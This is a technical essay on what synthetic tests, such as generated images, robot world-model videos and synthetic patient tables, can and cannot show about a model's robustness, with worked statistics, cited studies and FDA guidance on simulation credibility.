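Let $s$ be the true success rate in the videos, $a$ the share of successes that the judge recognises, and $b$ the share of failures that it accepts as successes. The measured rate is

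$$m = a\,s + b\,(1-s)$$

and the measured difference between two conditions is $(a-b)$ times the true one. If $a$ is 0.95 and $b$ is 0.10, a policy that succeeds in 90% of ordinary scenes and 10% of shifted ones will appear to succeed in 86.5% and 18.5%. The drop shrinks from 80 points to 68. The ranking survives as long as the judge makes the same mistakes with every policy and condition, which is doubtful when one condition contains objects the judge finds hard to see.

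Changing the judge did affect the correlation in *RoboWorld* (2026), which compared eight policies' results in generated video with their real RoboArena scores. RoboWorld's own score correlated with the real scores at 0.989 when GPT-4o judged the videos and 0.944 when Gemini 2.5 Flash did, though the order of the policies stayed largely the same. Using plain success rates instead made a bigger difference than changing the judge, lowering the correlation to 0.901 with GPT-4o and 0.876 with Gemini.

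Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to imitate human judges and describe its agreement with them as "near-perfect". On more than 5,000 videos, it gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and a score within one step 99.2% of the time. On the four-step scale, however, a one-step difference can change whether a run counts as having the right outcome, because a 2 means the right outcome in a flawed video and a 1 means the wrong outcome in a good video. The model is probably good enough to compare video models over thousands of runs, but less suited to deciding whether a policy fails in a particular scene.

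### Successes that never happened

The most common mistake video models make tends to be showing a robot succeeding when it would have failed. Ma and colleagues compared success rates in generated videos with real ones for four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a container. Models from a public competition often overestimated success because their videos looked plausible even when the robot had moved badly. In the closest comparison, two of the three competition models were overconfident. Ma and colleagues' own model, GigaWorld-1, was better calibrated.

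*PlayWorld* (2026) reports the same problem. Its predicted success rates correlated with those of real robots at 0.877, but imaginary successes can make predicted rates differ greatly from real ones. Some of the remaining disagreement may be sampling error in the real-robot results, since each policy had only 20 real trials. With 20 trials, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

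The errors are largest for policies that seldom succeed, according to *DreamTrue* (2026). This comparison used a conventional physics simulator as the reference instead of a real robot, with four policies, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. For the baseline video model, the line relating the predicted success rate $\hat s$ to the reference rate $s$ was

$$\hat s = 0.919\,s + 0.087$$

The baseline video model predicts 91% success for a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, but 18% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. Its videos often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. An attribute shift that ruins a policy would therefore look milder than it is. Training the model to follow the robot's actual movements more faithfully brought the line relating predicted to actual success close to the ideal and cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1.

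In the Veo study, by contrast, predicted success rates were lower than the real ones in both ordinary and shifted scenes. Veo had difficulty simulating contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another. Faults like these could make a policy fail in the video when it would have succeeded on the real robot.

Video models can overestimate or underestimate success, so no single correction suits all of them. Using generated ordinary scenes as base images can remove part of Veo's underestimation of success. It doesn't remove errors that occur only in edited scenes, or a bias that grows as the policy gets worse, like the baseline's in *DreamTrue*. A developer who needs an actual success rate has to calibrate the video model against some trials on the robot.

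### Small changes that make a policy fail

Evaluators most want to know which changes turn success into failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for seven video models. Its main results also rely on comparison with a physics simulator, which allows thousands of repeatable runs but doesn't show how well the results apply to hardware.

In the simulator, they moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and looked for adjacent steps between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 points. They picked 60 such pairs, remeasured the success rates in the simulator with new random seeds, and ran the same policies in each video model. The table shows how often the best video model for each kind of change identified the harder of the two conditions. The last column comes from repeating the simulator runs.

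| Change to the object | Best video model | Simulator, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 68.5% | 100% |
| Orientation | 59.0% | 95% |
| Size | 75.8% | 100% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so even the best models were not much better than chance at judging rotations. No model was best at all three. Ctrl-World led on size but scored only 35.9% on orientation, so a good result on one attribute is weak evidence of a good result on another.

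In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven video models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a 20-point fall. Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were smaller than those in the simulator.

That last figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the pairs. They looked for places where success changes sharply in the simulator. If a video model showed an equally sharp fall, but 20 degrees further round, it would show no change on the chosen pair and count as understating the effect, even though it had the size of the fall right. Misplacing the fall would still give a useful warning to a developer who wants to know whether rotation is a weakness at all, but it would be as bad as missing the fall entirely for one who wants to know whether the robot can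 handle a bottle at one particular angle.

The video models in *WorldFailBench* were also poor at ranking policies in unchanged conditions. The best had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's success rates, compared with 0.942 when the simulator was repeated. *DreamTrue* reached a Spearman correlation of 0.937 on tasks from the same simulator. The two studies used different video models and calculated their correlations differently. *DreamTrue* pooled 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, which can inflate a correlation. Each correlation in *WorldFailBench* compares five policies on a single task, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. Three of the five are versions of one policy trained on different amounts of data, and such similar policies are hard to rank.

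A model could agree with the simulator about success but not about why policies failed. The model with the correlation of 0.597 scored only 0.052 when the researchers compared the stage of the task at which each policy failed. In a task that involved sorting blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the video model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who trusted those videos would have worked on placing blocks, although the policy's main problem was grasping the small one.

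## What can a synthetic test certify about robustness?

A synthetic test can prove on its own that a model fails on particular images. Proving that the same failures occur in photographs, or that the model will reach a given accuracy in use, also requires real images, though sometimes only a few dozen.

### What each claim requires

The table lists four claims, roughly in order of how much evidence they need.

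| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| This model fails on these images | The images, and a check that their labels are right |
| It fails on real images of this kind | Photographs that match the failures, and ordinary photographs for comparison |
| Model A is more robust than model B to this shift | Both models' accuracy on photographs with and without the shift, or a synthetic test that has already ranked similar models correctly |
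| Its real accuracy under this shift is x% | A labelled random sample of the real images in question |

CLIP labelled the generated image of a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. This one error refutes the claim that CLIP recognises benches wherever a person would, even if nobody ever photographs a bench in a pool. It doesn't show whether photographs of real benches cause the same error, or how often.

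Successes on a synthetic test prove less than failures do, because a model that recognises every generated bench might still fail on the next one. Successes can only establish an upper limit on the failure rate, and only for images made in the same way.

### Why no generator comes with a guarantee

A guarantee would have to say how far a model's accuracy can change between generated and real images. Let $Q$ be the distribution of generated images with their labels and $P$ the distribution of real ones. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of images:

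$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The images that a model $f$ classifies correctly are one such set, so

$$|\text{acc}_P(f) - \text{acc}_Q(f)| \le \text{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance were 0.03, any model with 85% accuracy on the generated images would have between 82% and 88% accuracy on the real ones, whatever its design or training.

A detector that tells real images from generated ones shows how large the distance must be. Suppose it calls a share $t$ of the real images real, and wrongly calls a share $u$ of the generated ones real. Its balanced accuracy $a$, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of image, is $(t + 1 - u)/2$. The images it calls real form a set whose two probabilities differ by $t - u$, which equals $2a - 1$. Therefore

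$$\text{TV}(P,Q) \ge 2a - 1$$

Detectors already separate generated images from photographs almost perfectly. At a balanced accuracy of 0.99, the distance is at least 0.98, so under the inequality, real accuracy can differ from synthetic accuracy by 98 points. A model that scores 85% on generated images could then have any real accuracy from 0% to 100%.

A detector can rule out a useful guarantee but can't provide one, because its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the distance. If its balanced accuracy is 51%, the distance is at least 0.02, but a better detector might show that it is far larger.

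Other measures of distance don't solve the problem. The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, the images of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* shows that this distance can be arbitrarily small even when the two distributions share no images, and a model can then be right on one and wrong on the other.

The paper also considers a more favourable case, in which the generator can produce everything that occurs in reality. If no kind of image is more than $M$ times as common among real images as among generated ones, and the labels follow the same rule in both, then

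$$\text{error}_P(f) \le M \cdot \text{error}_Q(f)$$

Suppose no kind of image is more than $M$ times as common among real images as among generated ones. With $M = 5$, a 1% error rate on generated images would mean at most 5% on real ones. But if a detector correctly classifies 99% of real images and 99% of generated ones, the images it labels real are 99 times as common among real images as among generated ones. $M$ is then at least 99, and the limit on the real error rate rises to at least 99%. If the generator never produces some kind of real image, no finite $M$ exists. The paper concludes that a bound on $M$ can hardly be verified in realistic settings.

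Synthetic tests may still work in practice when the guarantee is empty, because the inequalities also cover models built to be wrong on photographs, which ordinary training would almost certainly never produce.

A small experiment in the same paper suggests that success in practice depends on the direction of the shift. The researchers trained networks on points from one disc, tested them on points from another, and gradually moved the discs apart. When they moved the training disc along the boundary between the two classes, the typical error stayed well below that of guessing, even after the discs no longer overlapped. When they moved it across the boundary, one class vanished from the training points and the error soon reached the level of guessing. For images, nobody knows in advance which case applies, so researchers have to show transfer by experiment.

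### No failures in 300 images

Suppose a model classifies 300 generated snow scenes correctly, without a single failure. If its true failure rate on such images is $r$, the chance of this result is $(1-r)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so if none of $n$ images fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the limit is about 1%.

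That limit applies only to images from the same generator, prompts, settings and filter. If the evaluator changes the prompt from "in snow" to "in a blizzard" or installs a new version of the generator, they have to restart the count from zero. If a filter discarded snow scenes in which the object was hard to see, the limit doesn't cover those scenes either.

The 300 images must also be independent. Suppose they come from 30 prompts with ten images each, and images from the same prompt nearly always succeed or fail together. The test then provides little more information than 30 independent ones would, so the limit is about 10%.

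Testing many attributes weakens the result too. With 50 attributes and a separate 95% limit for each, two or three limits could be wrong by chance. Having 95% confidence that all 50 hold requires raising each attribute's limit after 300 successes from 1% to 2.3%.

This arithmetic does not show that the limit also holds for photographs. For the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested on flies, a limit of 1% would have been correct for the generated images but too low by a factor of eight for photographs.

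### What a few photographs add

A developer can often show with very few photographs that a failure on synthetic images also occurs on real ones. Suppose a model fails on generated backpacks in wheat fields, and the developer photographs 20 backpacks in wheat fields and 20 in ordinary places. The model gets 8 of the wheat-field photographs wrong and 1 of the others. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The photographs are therefore good evidence that the failure recurs, although the model's real error rate on backpacks in wheat fields could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%.

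Measuring accuracy takes more. For $n$ independent photographs and a true accuracy of $A$, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

With 200 photographs and 80% accuracy, that is 5.5 points either way.

| Photographs | Margin at 80% accuracy | Upper limit on the failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 3.0% |
| 200 | 5.5 points | 1.5% |
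| 800 | 2.8 points | 0.4% |

A margin of 5.5 points is wide, but without any photographs the only guarantee is that the same model's accuracy lies between 0% and 100%. Halving the margin takes four times as many photographs, so the first 200 narrow the range far more than any later 200.

Comparing two models takes fewer photographs if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose only model A is right on 21 of the 200 photographs and only model B is right on 9. Model A leads by 6 points with a margin of error of 5.3 points, so it is probably more accurate under this shift. If each model were tested on a separate set of 200 photographs, the margin would be about 8 points and the same lead would be inconclusive. The comparison doesn't show that model A is more *robust*, because it may lead by 6 points on ordinary photographs as well.

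All these margins are valid only if the photographs are a random sample of the images that matter. They don't cover bias from choosing clear pictures, using one camera or searching a single website. That bias can be larger than the margin, as *CIFAR-10-Warehouse* showed with its two photo sites.

A synthetic test can help an evaluator decide which photographs to take. The evaluator could generate images for 50 attributes, find the five on which the model does worst, and photograph only those. Accuracy on the photographs is a fair estimate for each of the five, because the evaluator didn't use the photographs to choose them. The photographs don't measure accuracy on the other 45 attributes, and the model may do worse on some of those in reality than it did in the synthetic test.

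### Correcting a synthetic score

An evaluator who can't photograph an attribute may still be able to correct the synthetic score for it. The correction uses another condition $c$ for which both photographs and generated images exist:

$$\hat A_{\text{real, shifted}} = A_{\text{generated, shifted}} + \big(A_{\text{real},\,c} - A_{\text{generated},\,c}\big)$$

The bracket is the measured gap between real and generated images. If $c$ is the ordinary, unshifted condition, the gap is the generator gap with its sign reversed, and the formula amounts to subtracting the synthetic drop from the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. For the three invented models and their wheat fields, this gives:

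| Model | Generated wheat fields (%) | Corrected (%) | Photographed wheat fields (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 73 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 66 | 52 |
| C | 78 | 62 | 41 |

In this example, generated images are easier than photographs, and the gap is larger for wheat fields than for ordinary scenes, so the corrected scores are still 16 points too high on average.

The formula assumes that the gap is the same for the calibration condition and the new attribute. That assumption failed for the street scenes that Loiseau and colleagues tested. The generated fog was too hard and the generated night too easy for many models, so a correction learned from fog would have raised night scores that were already too high. The gap also varied between models, so a single correction would have been wrong for some of them.

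An evaluator can test the assumption by measuring the gap for several attributes and predicting each one from the others. The average error of those predictions estimates the uncertainty better than the sampling margin does. It still understates the uncertainty if the new attribute is unlike all the calibrated ones, for example if the calibration used changes in weather and the new attribute is material.

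Correction doesn't save photographs if the evaluator measures only one attribute. If the calibration uses 200 photographs and the model gets 80% of them right, the corrected score has a margin of at least 5.5 points, however many images the evaluator generates. Two hundred photographs of the attribute itself would give the same margin without the assumption. Correction does save photographs when one calibration serves ten attributes, since 200 photographs then replace 2,000, but any error in the measured gap affects all ten results in the same direction.

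Prediction-powered inference uses a similar formula, but all its images are real, and a model labels most of them instead of a person. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on 20,000 real photographs is 84% when judged by the labelling model. On a random 200 of those photographs, its accuracy is 85% when judged by the model and 81% when judged by people. The corrected estimate is 84 − 4 = 80%. If the labelling model is wrong about whether the classifier is right on 6% of the photographs, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the 200 human labels alone. The correction comes from a random sample of the same photographs, so the method doesn't have to assume that a gap measured on one kind of image holds for another. It can't estimate accuracy under conditions for which there are no photographs.

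### Synthetic shifts as a calibration set

In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) used synthetic shifts to learn how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy, then applied that relation to real images without labels.

A classifier gives its chosen label a probability, which serves as its confidence. Let $\text{AC}_B$ be the average confidence on ordinary images and $\text{AC}_T$ the average on the new ones. The difference of confidences is

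$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_B - \text{AC}_T$$

Guillory and colleagues calculated this difference for ImageNet-C's corruptions, where they also knew the drop in accuracy, and fitted a straight line to predict the drop from the difference. Suppose that on this line, accuracy falls 1.2 points for each point of lost confidence. If confidence falls by 15 points on a new set of photographs, the predicted drop in accuracy is 18 points.

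They tried this with 12 networks on six natural test sets, including versions of ImageNetV2, video frames, renditions and sketches. The table gives average errors in percentage points. The Fréchet distance is computed like the FID, but with features from the tested network.

| Method | Natural shifts | Corruptions left out of the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 23 | 33 |
| Take average confidence as the accuracy | 9.2 | 7.6 |
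| Fréchet distance, calibrated on corruptions | Above 9.2 | 3.9 |
| Difference of confidences, no calibration | 7.2 | – |
| Difference of confidences, calibrated on corruptions | 5.0 | 3.9 |

An average error of 5 points is good when the average drop is 23, but the corruptions contributed only modestly to that result. Subtracting the network's drop in confidence from its ordinary accuracy, with no calibration, already reduced the error to 7.2 points. Most of the information came from the network's confidence on the real photographs, so the method still needs photographs from the shifted distribution, though they can be unlabeled.

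The results for the Fréchet distance show the risk of validating methods on synthetic data alone. It tied for the best result on unseen corruptions but did worse than plain average confidence on natural shifts, a weakness that testing on the corruptions could not have revealed.

The calibrated method also failed clearly in two cases. On ImageNet-A, its average error was 39 points, and calibrating on natural shifts instead of corruptions reduced this only to 29. The method brought no improvement for the network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. Guillory and colleagues suspect that synthetic distortions are a misleading calibration set for that network because it was trained against them. A developer who has already used a synthetic shift to improve a model should therefore calibrate on a different shift.

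### Synthetic patients

The strongest result for a purely synthetic test comes from tables, not images. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposed 3S Testing, a method for data in which each row is a person and each column a property such as age.

The method trains a generator on the real test data, so that it learns how the columns depend on one another. The evaluator then chooses new values for the columns that will change, such as the ages in an older population. The generator fills in the other columns to match, and the evaluator runs the model on the new rows. If $x_c$ are the chosen columns and $x_r$ the rest, the shifted distribution is

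$$p_{\text{shifted}}(x) = p(x_r \mid x_c)\; p_{\text{new}}(x_c)$$

The first factor comes from the original data and stays fixed. The method therefore assumes that 70-year-olds in the new population resemble 70-year-olds in the old one in every other recorded property, and that the outcome depends on those properties in the same way.

van Breugel and colleagues tested this on cancer patients. They trained several kinds of prediction model, and the generator, on American data, then estimated the models' accuracy for British patients from the distribution of some of the British patients' features. The true accuracy came from a British dataset.

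| Method | British data it used | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3S Testing | Distribution of some features | 2.3 |
| American patients, resampled to match | Distribution of some features | 18.0 |
| Difference of confidences | All features, no outcomes | 20.1 |
| American test set, unchanged | None | 25.8 |

3S Testing also ranked the models correctly, which the American test set and the resampling did not. The poor result for the difference of confidences needn't contradict the image results. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that methods based on predicted probabilities may not suit the models commonly used for tabular data, many of which aren't neural networks.

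This tabular test had two advantages that most image tests lack. Its generator learned from the same data as the test, whereas a text-to-image model learns from captioned web pictures and may draw every plate empty. Its columns also have names, so the evaluator can state exactly what changes and what stays fixed. In an image test, a fixed $p(x_r \mid x_c)$ would mean that adding snow changes the rest of the image only as it does in real photographs, an assumption that confounding shifts violate.

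To estimate uncertainty, van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and measure how much their results differ. The resulting intervals covered the true accuracy more often than those from ordinary resampling. The intervals can reveal an unstable generator, but not a false assumption about the shift, because every generator shares that assumption. The researchers warn that assumptions need particular care when shifts are large, and suggest that the trend across scenarios may still be informative when the absolute estimates are wrong.

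### How a regulator judges simulated evidence

*Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (US Food and Drug Administration [FDA], 2023) sets out how makers of medical devices should justify relying on a simulation. It covers models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. Pathmanathan (2024), in an FDA webinar of the same title, listed standalone statistical and data-driven models as outside the guidance's scope. A text-to-image generator is a data-driven model, so the guidance doesn't formally apply to most generated tests, but its reasoning applies well to them.

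The framework has nine steps. The maker first states the question of interest, which must be about the real world and not the simulation. Pathmanathan's example is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads it is likely to face. "Is the device safe?" would be too broad. The maker then states the context of use, which is what the simulation contributes to the answer and what other evidence is used with it. The maker also assesses the risk that a wrong result would lead to a harmful decision.

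In the next three steps, before the validation study, the maker plans what evidence to collect, sets a target for its quality based on the risk, and explains why the planned evidence would be enough. For a bench test, the lowest grade might be a single physical sample, and the highest might be a statistically relevant number of samples. After the study, the maker judges whether the evidence was adequate and writes a report on the simulation's credibility.

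This framework assesses a simulation's credibility separately for each use. Suppose a company sells software that detects skin cancer in photographs, and generates versions of those photographs as they would look under yellow indoor light. If the company uses the generated images only to decide which lighting to photograph next, an unrealistic image wastes some effort. But if it tests the software on them instead of on real photographs, the same flaw could hide cancers the software misses. The second use needs much stronger evidence, even though the generator and images are the same.

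According to Pathmanathan, the guidance doesn't specify the level of credibility needed for a submission, and final decisions rest on engineering and clinical judgement.

A separate FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), defines synthetic data as data created artificially, for instance by statistical modelling or computer simulation. It doesn't rule out their use, but calls for a full explanation of how the maker generated them and why they are fit for purpose. The draft also recommends that test data represent the patients and equipment the device is for, and that they generally come from different sites than the development data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation. Even a large number of synthetic images derived from one hospital's scans would do little to meet that recommendation.

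These are recommendations, not legal requirements. The AI document dates from January 2025, and FDA has listed a final version among its planned guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a synthetic attribute-shift test should give:

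- the exact claim, and the real images to which it applies
- the generator's version, the settings and filter, and the number of prompts as well as images
- each model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, base images and shifted images
- the number of photographs that show the shift, their source, and whether the people who chose them could see the models' predictions
- accuracy on those photographs, with its margin
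- for any corrected score, the attributes used to measure the gap and the error when predicting an attribute left out of the calibration
- for any claim about rankings, the number of models and design families, and the agreement that remains after accounting for ordinary accuracy
- the synthetic failures that did not recur in photographs, and those that nobody checked
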